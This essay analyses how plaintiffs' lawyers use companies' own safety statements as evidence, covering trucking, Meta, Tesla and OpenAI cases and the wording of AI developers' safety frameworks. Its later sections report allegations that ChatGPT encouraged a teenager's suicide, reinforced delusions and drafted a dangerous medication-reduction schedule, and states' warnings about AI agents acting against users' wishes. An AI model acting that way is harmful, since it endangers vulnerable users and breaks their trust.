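Relying on objections at trial is risky for the company, because its lawyer has only seconds to object and jurors may think the company has something to hide. In Georgia, a denied pretrial motion preserves the company's objections for appeal, so a sweeping motion can help the company even if the judge denies it. Verdict Magazine therefore advises plaintiffs' lawyers to ask the judge to postpone the ruling instead of denying the motion. The company's lawyer then has to object again at trial and may not do so in time.

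### Appeals over closing arguments

To win an appeal by arguing that the plaintiff's lawyer went too far, a defendant has to show that the lawyer's argument probably affected the result. *Regalado v. Callaghan* (2016), a California case about the explosion of a propane pool heater, shows how hard this is. In closing, the plaintiff's lawyer told jurors, "You are the conscience of this community." He said that courthouses exist for one reason, "to keep the community safe", and that in civil cases the jury tells wrongdoers they will have to pay if they do "this stuff in our community". The jury found for the plaintiff.

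The Court of Appeal agreed with the defendant, Callaghan, that these remarks were improper. But as Winston & Strawn explains, it found them too brief to have been prejudicial, so it let the plaintiff's verdict stand. Defense lawyers now cite the decision when they ask judges to ban such arguments in advance, and Fineman relied on it in the San Mateo County Superior Court rulings.

The Kansas Supreme Court also found the remark about safe and unsafe medicine in *Castleberry* harmless. In 2018, a Michigan appeals court ruled the same way on an argument that a hospital's residents hadn't acted in the "safest" manner possible. A plaintiff's lawyer might therefore decide that one improper sentence is worth the risk.

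A lawyer who builds the whole closing around the community runs a bigger risk. In *Fyffe v. Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority* (2014), a lawyer called the jurors the guardians of the safety of all the moms, dads, children and grandparents who ride the trains. The Massachusetts Appeals Court thought this was so prejudicial that a later instruction couldn't cure it. In *Fitzpatrick v. Wendy's* (2019), the same court held that a lawyer shouldn't have asked jurors whether they were going to "enforce" the safety rules in "our community". It also disapproved of using "we" and "us" to put the jurors on the plaintiff's side, Bexis notes. A lawyer can use Friedman and Malone's method without any of this language, by putting the company's rule next to the blank log and asking whether a reasonably careful company would have let the van leave.

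### Werner v. Blake

A company can also win on appeal after a jury faults its safety practices, if the court finds that those practices didn't legally cause the injury. The Texas Supreme Court ruled this way in *Werner Enterprises v. Blake* in June 2025.

On an icy day in December 2014, a pickup carrying Jennifer Blake and her three children went out of control on Interstate 20 in West Texas. It crossed the grass median into the path of a truck belonging to Werner, a large trucking company. The crash killed Blake's seven-year-old son and paralyzed her twelve-year-old daughter. Werner's driver, Shiraz Ali, was a trainee whose supervisor was asleep in the back of the cab. Ali was going about 50 miles an hour, well below the speed limit but, the Blakes argued, much too fast for ice.

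The family's lawyers argued that Werner had trained and supervised Ali badly and had sent an inexperienced driver into dangerous weather on a time-sensitive delivery. In 2018 a Houston jury found Werner and Ali negligent and awarded about $90 million, which grew to more than $100 million with interest. A Texas appeals court upheld the award in 2023.

The Supreme Court reversed it and ordered that the Blakes receive nothing. Under Texas law, the defendant's carelessness must have been a substantial factor in causing the injury. Showing that the injury would not have happened without it is not enough. If Ali had been driving more slowly, his truck would have been somewhere else when the pickup crossed the median, or would have hit it less hard. But the court held that his speed had only put the truck in that place at that moment, and that the pickup's sudden move into oncoming traffic was the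 sole proximate cause. The claims about training and supervision also failed, because they depended on Ali's driving having caused the crash.

The court didn't need to decide whether Werner had trained its drivers properly or whether the Blakes' lawyers had appealed to the jurors' fears. Even a clear admission that Werner had broken its own training rules would not have saved the verdict. Still, the award stood for seven years before the court overturned it, and a company with less money or a more nervous insurer might have settled.

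## What happened when technology companies were confronted with their own safety statements?

Werner escaped a judgment of more than $100 million because its driver's speed was not a legal cause of the crash. Meta and Google also relied on causation in the first trial over whether social media apps addict children, but the jury rejected that defense and in March 2026 awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley. Much of the evidence against Meta was what its executives had said and written about young users.

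### The social media addiction trial

Kaley said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 or 11 (reports differ), and that compulsive use left her with depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing fixation on supposed flaws in her appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Section 230, a federal law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers therefore blamed the apps' design, including autoplay, constant notifications and endless feeds, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Hers was the first of three bellwethers, test cases that help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth.

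Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in February. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, began by saying that people can help the vulnerable, ignore them or "prey upon them". Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg agreed a reasonable company shouldn't prey on them, and added that it should try to help the people who use its services. Like the question about needlessly exposing drivers to danger, Lanier's point was almost impossible to reject, and agreeing with it proved nothing about Instagram. But Zuckerberg had told the jury in his own words what a reasonable company does, which is close to what jurors in a negligence case have to decide.

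Lanier then turned to Meta's rule against children under 13 on Instagram, which Zuckerberg had told Congress about. Lanier showed him internal documents estimating that more than 4 million underage children were using Instagram, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Another document, from 2020, showed how often 11-year-olds came back to Meta's apps. "I thought y'all didn't have any of those?" Lanier asked, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Zuckerberg answered that the company tries to detect children who lie about their age, and conceded that "a meaningful number" still get in.

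The age limit is harder to use against a company than the brake-check rule. It forbids children to join but doesn't specify how many Meta has to catch, so the presence of 4 million underage users doesn't by itself prove that Meta broke its word. Lanier had better evidence, a document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." It suggests that people at Meta wanted to bring in some of the children the rule was supposed to keep out.

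Zuckerberg had also told Congress that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend on the app. Lanier produced company documents that discussed such goals, along with later "milestones" that projected daily use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said that Meta once had time goals but that he had dropped them, and that time spent was only a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable. That could be true, since a company can forecast use of its product without ordering anyone to increase it, but to believe him, jurors had to accept a fine distinction between a milestone and a goal.

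Lanier also questioned Zuckerberg about Meta's deliberate decision to allow beauty filters. Lanier said that all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns. Zuckerberg said that Meta had paused filters that imitate plastic surgery, then let users create them again but declined to recommend them. He called this a reasonable balance between well-being and free expression. Defense advisers want witnesses to give this kind of answer because it offers jurors a reason other than money for the company's decision. Lanier could still point to the experts' warnings and to an internal document that mentioned "known negative effects" of more screen time, such as disrupted sleep.

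Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, then questioned Zuckerberg, who testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of the company's advertising revenue. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's old motto, "move fast and break things", had been about software and never about users' well-being.

But Schmidt's main defense was causation. He accepted that Kaley had struggled with her mental health and denied that Instagram was a substantial factor. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media use as a factor in her problems. Google made similar arguments and added that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media.

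### What did the jurors rely on?

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) is the best evidence of what the jury decided. It contains seven questions. Two were whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. The other five were about warnings. Jurors had to decide whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors, whether users would fail to realize this, whether Meta's warnings were inadequate, whether a reasonable platform would have warned people, and whether the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

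The jury answered yes every time, by ten votes to two, according to Good Morning America (2026). California requires only nine of twelve votes in a civil case.

No question on the verdict form concerned the age limit or Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress. The jurors could have found Meta negligent because of its broken assurances, its internal research or the design of the app. The internal documents were most directly relevant to whether Meta knew of the danger, but jurors could also answer yes if they found that it should have known.

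Two jurors told reporters more about the deliberations. One, who gave her name as Victoria, said of Zuckerberg's testimony that "he changed it back and forth, and that didn't sit well with us", according to The Standard. She also said the jury had looked at what process the platforms had to prevent harm. The other, Matthew, said they had deliberated for almost two weeks because they went through every witness's evidence.

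Victoria's comments suggest that the contradictions hurt Meta partly by making its chief executive less believable. They also suggest that jurors were interested in what the company had done to protect children, not only in what it had promised. But she was one of twelve jurors, and people are often wrong about what influenced them.

The lawyers' explanations deserve more caution. *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* (Clough, 2026) reports that Lanier credited his success to catching a well-prepared executive off guard. It also reports that jurors didn't find Zuckerberg credible. Lanier would naturally give his own questioning some of the credit. Kaley's legal team called the verdict a referendum on an entire industry, but it was one case, in which two jurors sided with the companies throughout.

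Half of the award, $3 million, was compensatory damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. Victoria said that jurors used an average salary to work out what Kaley might earn over 40 years. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Victoria also said that the jury "wanted them to feel it", which is a proper reason for punitive damages but not for compensatory ones. Her account of the salary calculation suggests that the jurors didn't let this wish affect the compensatory damages.

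In early June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta's and YouTube's requests for a new trial. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). During the trial, their lawyers repeatedly questioned whether the evidence and arguments intruded on Section 230's protection. If an appeals court decides that they did, the companies could win without refuting anything in Meta's internal documents.

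### When the statement itself is the violation

Kaley's lawyers used Meta's statements as evidence that it had been careless, while New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over the statements themselves. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*. Action News Jax's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law at trial* (2026) reports that the jurors had watched a recording of Zuckerberg's deposition.

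Meta had to pay about $375 million in civil fines. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), a judge later compared the company to a polluting factory and ordered it to change its apps and pay another $567 million to reduce the harm to young people in the state.

A company has fewer defenses when a state accuses it of making a misleading safety statement. Wal-Mart could argue in *Wright* that its manual required more than ordinary care, but a company that tells parents its app is safe gains nothing by showing that the law didn't require the app to be that safe. The state still has to prove that the statement was misleading, which is easier when the statement is specific.

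The number of statements can matter too, because states can often seek a penalty for each violation. In a separate trial in September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

Tennessee's case against Meta reached a jury in August 2026. On cross-examination, the state's lawyer asked Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, about a colleague's 2020 research presentation called "Teen Fundamentals". MLex (2026) reports that she told jurors Meta knew some teens were using Instagram more than they wanted, and that it had responded by building tools to give them and their parents more control. The case settled before a verdict, so we don't know whether jurors accepted her explanation.

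Two days later, 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement of their claims against Meta. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the total at $17 billion, below the $18 billion maximum in Insurance Journal's report, and says that a court still had to approve the settlement. *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media* (Hall, 2026), a Nashville television station's report on the lawsuit, describes the company's own documents as central to Tennessee's case. The documents may have increased what Meta was willing to pay, but Meta also faced thousands of other claims and had already lost two jury trials that year.

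The private suits have mostly settled as well. All four defendants settled before trial with a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, which had sought more than $60 million in a bellwether case chosen from about 1,200 (Fortune, 2026). In the second Los Angeles bellwether, Meta settled at the end of October (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*, 2026), and Snap then settled during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Kaley's trial therefore remains the main evidence of how a jury responds to this material in an individual's injury case.

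### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, and they took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami.

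The plaintiffs claimed that the way Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. Their lawyers used public statements that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had made about Autopilot. After the verdict, their lead trial lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said that Tesla had designed the system only for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it on other roads. He said that Musk, meanwhile, told the world that Autopilot drove better than humans.

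Schreiber's complaint combines a limit that Tesla set for its own product with a public claim by Musk that made the limit seem unnecessary. The limit resembles the brake-check rule because jurors can easily see that McGee's car was on the wrong kind of road. Musk's claim could help explain why a driver would take his eyes off the road.

Tesla blamed McGee, saying that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and wasn't looking where he was going. Werner had won in Texas with a similar argument, that someone else's driving caused the crash. But the Miami jury could divide the blame between McGee and Tesla, and in August 2025 it assigned 33% to Tesla. The company owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.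 Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the total.

Tesla then asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Its lawyers argued, among other things, that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury, according to Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site. Bloom refused in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla planned to appeal.

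That argument shows only that Tesla's lawyers thought Musk's statements had hurt their case. Schreiber also attributed the verdict to what he called Tesla's misrepresentations, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Both sides had reason to emphasize the statements, Tesla to get a new trial and Schreiber to describe the verdict as a judgment on the company's honesty. The jury might have reached the same result from the car's design alone.

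### Two trials that Tesla won

Tesla had won earlier Autopilot trials, including one in which the plaintiffs relied on an internal safety document. Micah Lee died in 2019 when his Model 3 veered off a highway near Los Angeles and hit a tree. At the 2023 trial, his passengers' lawyer showed jurors a 2017 Tesla safety analysis that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a possible problem, Reuters reported. Tesla answered that the analysis didn't identify a defect and was meant to help engineers deal with anything that could theoretically go wrong. It also said that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could tell whether Autopilot was on. The jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

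The document showed that Tesla had thought about the danger, but the plaintiffs also had to connect that danger to a flaw in this car. Companies that test their products carefully will have many such documents, and a jury that understands this may not hold one against them.

In the other case, also from 2023, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a curb in Los Angeles while on Autopilot. Tesla pointed out that its user manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets. The jury awarded her nothing, and jurors said afterward that Tesla had made clear the car couldn't drive itself. A company's own words can help it, then, if they specifically warned the customer and the customer ignored them. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the injured people had never agreed to Tesla's instructions, and the plaintiffs could counter those instructions with Musk's more enthusiastic statements.

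### Raine v. OpenAI

No comparable suit against an AI developer seems to have reached a verdict yet. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best-known one, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

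In an amended complaint that October, the Raines relied on OpenAI's rules for how its chatbot should behave. They said the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before releasing the model that Adam later used, OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should act. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was to help users who brought up self-harm feel heard and direct them to support, and was not to change the subject or end the conversation.

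The Raines' argument differs slightly from the one in the delivery company's case. They claim not only that OpenAI broke a rule, but also that it replaced a strict rule with a looser one, and that the new rule helped keep Adam talking. The earlier rule could help them prove that refusing was feasible. OpenAI can reply that it made the change for safety reasons, because a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. A jury would then have to judge whether the new rule was reasonable, which is harder than checking whether somebody followed it.

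The Raines also have simpler evidence of feasibility. They allege that OpenAI could automatically block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. A lawyer could ask a corporate representative what the copyright block does, why it exists, and why the company had no similar block for suicide. Jurors could then infer OpenAI's priorities from what it chose to build, even if it had broken no rule.

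On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content. "Our top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse," it wrote. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for slogans like this about a company's top priority. OpenAI might object that the post describes improvements planned after Adam's death, since plaintiffs generally can't use such improvements to prove negligence. But California courts don't apply that restriction to strict product liability, which the Raines also claim.

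In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. It cited its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

The terms of use have the same weakness as Instagram's age limit. They tell users what not to do, and the Raines' lawyers can ask what OpenAI did when a teenager ignored them. The 100 referrals are stronger evidence for OpenAI because they show its product acting. They could also hurt the company, because the system had a chance to do more each time it detected the danger. If jurors think as Victoria did in Kaley's case, they will want to know what process was in place after the first few warnings.

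### The other private suits

In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge was available, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Raine* is one of them, as the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) shows. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of early December 2026, the coordinated cases appear to have no public trial date or deposition testimony.

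The coordinated plaintiffs mostly allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or explained how to carry them out, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Others have sued over medical advice or violence, including a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees that OpenAI owed no duty, a jury may never hear about its safety promises. If the case continues, any internal rule about detecting violent plans would help the plaintiff show that OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm.

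In October 2026, parents sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The same month, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected them to join the coordinated cases.

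A plaintiff who wins may still have trouble collecting from a smaller developer. Character Technologies, the chatbot company that settled the *Garcia* case, was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026, according to the Tennessee Attorney General (2026). In those proceedings, the Attorney General joined other states in raising concerns about the company's safety practices.

### The states against OpenAI

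On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight states share outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

Their main accusation resembles New Mexico's case against Meta: OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. Bernard and Hendrix describe several kinds of company statement that the states attack:

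- assurances of safety, especially to parents, and claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable"
- age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for the app
- a pledge to devote a larger share of computing power to safety research, which the states say OpenAI didn't keep
- OpenAI's nonprofit status, which they say it has largely abandoned

The computing pledge is probably the easiest of these to test. If OpenAI named a share and a deadline, the states should be able to tell from its records whether it met them. But they would also need to show that the broken pledge misled consumers, and a parent choosing an app for a child may never have heard of it. Parents are more likely to have seen the age rating, although a rating doesn't promise any particular safeguard. "Trustworthy" is even vaguer, so the states would need evidence of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers and what OpenAI knew about them.

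OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Meta's executive in Tennessee gave a similar answer when she described the tools Instagram had built. OpenAI's statement also gives the states new claims to test. A lawyer could ask the company's representative what makes the protections "industry-leading", when OpenAI introduced each one, and how many teenagers' accounts use them.

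Most of these complaints are about how a chatbot treats the people who use it. The Raines rely on rules for the chatbot's behavior, and the states rely mainly on promises to the public. AI safety frameworks deal with a different kind of danger, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and they don't appear to be the basis of the main claims by either the Raines or the states.

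The eight states suing OpenAI warn about AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). To support those demands, lawyers would have good reason to request OpenAI's safety framework in discovery, along with the test results and internal decisions that show how the company applied it.

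## How would the questions work on vague AI safety framework language?

A lawyer who wants to question OpenAI about its safety framework must first work out which document to use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, while its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to severe risks. When OpenAI (2026) released the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and covered practices that go beyond the law. Three months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The lawyer should therefore establish early which text applied on the day of the decision.

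Anthropic also keeps its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separate from its compliance frameworks, where it says it deals with the definitions in California's SB 53. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on December 2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April.

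The commitments in these documents come in four kinds. Some name a definite act or number. Some impose a duty but define it with a vague word such as "adequate" or "appropriate". Some let the company decide whether or how to act. The rest are stated aims. A lawyer using Friedman and Malone's method wants a requirement that is clear, specific, hard to dispute and connected to the injury, and few of these commitments meet all four conditions.

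### Definite acts and numbers

Anthropic writes that it "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is the company's account of the dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Jurors could understand this rule at once, and the publication dates would show whether Anthropic had kept it. Its promise to give at least 200 employees an unredacted copy would also be easy to understand and check. But a report that came out three weeks late probably didn't injure anyone, so proving the delay would do little to help a plaintiff win.

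Anthropic's chief executive made a definite promise that is more closely connected to danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, worries about AI systems that build their own successors with no human involvement. He promises that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the passage and calls the offer inadequate. If a company log showed researchers using the model for that purpose on the ninth day, a lawyer could explain the violation to jurors as easily as the blank line for the brake check.

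The company could still argue that the model didn't advance the frontier, that training ended earlier than the plaintiff thinks, or that the project was safety research, so the lawyer should get the witness to agree on each of these points before producing the log. Amodei also called the wait an experiment, and it appears in an essay, not in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company could presumably drop it without following the policy's procedure for changes.

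Keeping the promise wouldn't prove that 14 days was long enough. In the same essay, Amodei suggests that a legally required wait might start at 60 to 90 days. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask why the company thought 14 days was enough for itself. Anthropic could answer that a law would also slow its competitors, and that 14 days was only a first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

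OpenAI's required reviews probably come closest to the brake check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A witness would find it hard to deny that reviewing a model protects the people who will use it or suffer from its misuse. If nobody carried out the review, the plaintiff can show that the company clearly broke an important rule. If somebody did, the lawyer has to argue that the review was careless, and jurors again have to judge what a reasonable company would have done.

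### Duties with an elastic word

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI checks whether the risks left after its safeguards exceed acceptable levels. If they do, OpenAI won't release the model "unless additional mitigation measures are implemented that sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI decides what is acceptable and sufficient, even though the rule sounds like a prohibition. No witness would argue for releasing a model with unacceptable risks, but a witness can agree with the whole rule and then say that the company judged the risk acceptable.

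The lawyer can make the clause more specific by asking how OpenAI applies it. Before releasing a model, the company tests it and compares the scores with thresholds set in advance. A score above a threshold indicates that the model may be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The lawyer would request the thresholds and the model's scores. If a score was above its threshold and OpenAI released the model without new safeguards, that would look bad. OpenAI would answer that the scores are only part of a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the framework supports that answer.

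The framework also describes a past practice that could help a plaintiff. OpenAI says that, out of caution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. It gives this as an example and doesn't promise to do it every time. Still, a lawyer could ask whether OpenAI did the same for the model in the lawsuit, and a witness who said no would have to explain why the company had been less cautious.

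If an employee reports that Anthropic has broken its policy and the report proves correct, the company says it will "take appropriate and proportional corrective action". That wording is vague, and jurors would struggle to say whether a warning to a manager was proportional. But Anthropic also promises to investigate promptly, write down the report and its findings, and update its board every quarter. If an employee warned about a missing safeguard and the company has no record of looking into it, the lawyer can ask where the record is instead of arguing about what was proportional.

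### Discretionary clauses

OpenAI writes in the same framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains." This isn't a rule in Friedman and Malone's sense, because it doesn't require anything. OpenAI could never speak to an outside expert and still not violate it. Google DeepMind uses slightly firmer terms, describing its framework as involving outsiders "where required or appropriate". That suggests the company should involve them when appropriate, but doesn't specify who decides when that is.

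Other clauses specify who decides but not how. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, "will make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy" of a risk assessment. The company would depart from the policy if only one of them approved an assessment, but not if both approved a poor one.

This kind of clause does identify whom to question. Anthropic's chief executive has to approve each Risk Report personally, so the apex doctrine may not protect the chief executive from a deposition. A judge might well find that this gives the executive knowledge nobody else could supply. But the Responsible Scaling Officer would know much of the same history, and the company would surely offer that person instead.

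Google's framework has a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, finds the latest version an improvement but says that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The analysis also welcomes a tougher security standard, which adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals to a standard from the research organization RAND. An expert witness can compare the specific precautions in an outside standard with what Google did, so a plaintiff might get more from the security provisions than from the governance section.

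### Stated aims

Google describes its framework as a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks that may arise" from its models. Almost nothing Google did could count as breaking this. Anthropic says more explicitly that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements, are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so a witness can answer most questions about a missed goal by repeating that statement.

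But some of the goals are specific enough to test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a plan to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as everyone who took part in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company reported reaching the goal on October 6, nearly three months early. If it had missed the date, a plaintiff couldn't have claimed a broken promise, but could have asked what the company did about the weaknesses in the meantime. Because it succeeded, Anthropic would now have trouble arguing that this kind of testing isn't feasible.

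Companies also write aims as statements about what developers in general ought to do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases (detailed arguments backed by evidence) an "aspirational north star", so it hasn't promised to produce one. But a lawyer could ask its representative whether the company still believes such documentation should be required, and then whether it had any before it continued training the model in the lawsuit.

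The lawyer could ask the same question even more directly about Anthropic's policy. A table in the policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The recommendations typically begin, "A frontier developer should make a strong argument that", and then describe a danger the developer should show it has contained. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone, because a careful company that paused would leave AI development to less careful ones. The lawyer would ask whether Anthropic is a frontier developer, and then whether it made the strong argument it says such developers should make. In most states, the answer could be evidence of what careful conduct involves. Anthropic would reply, much as Wal-Mart did in *Wright*, that recommending something better than reasonable care doesn't make it a legal duty.

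### Where could the rule come from?

Friedman and Malone's method relies on documents like the delivery company's manual to make a vague law concrete. But an AI developer's framework may require only "appropriate" safeguards, which gives jurors another vague standard. A lawyer can often get only a general principle from it, such as that developers should understand what a model can do before they release it. A witness can accept that principle and still maintain that the company understood its model.

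The lawyer therefore has to look for the rule in other documents that the frameworks mention. OpenAI says it keeps an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for deciding whether something counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. The plan probably names people and sets deadlines, because staff have to use it in a hurry. A plaintiff whose injury followed an earlier incident would want the plan much more than the public framework.

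Safety reports on particular models can also supply rules. Anthropic's policy requires it either to keep safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to track and report noteworthy changes. Suppose a Risk Report described a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and the company then switched the filter off for some customers without reporting the change. A lawyer could compare the report with what happened without asking anyone whether the filter was adequate.

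A company's conclusion about its own model can be just as useful. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that this required stronger safeguards. After such an announcement, the company's representative couldn't easily call the danger speculative, and the lawyer could go straight to asking which safeguards the company required and when each was working. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. OpenAI could cite that figure as evidence of the burden, but a plaintiff could also cite it to show that the company thought monitoring was worth the extra compute.

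Some executives' statements are much more useful than others. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Nobody outside the company can check that, because it depends on what Anthropic believes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports a more useful statement, that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Because the statement covers "all" such uses, a single unmonitored session would contradict it.

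Lawyers can also look in earlier versions of a framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company replaced that approach in February 2026. An October 2024 revision had already raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six and dropped some specific testing instructions, such as how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities.

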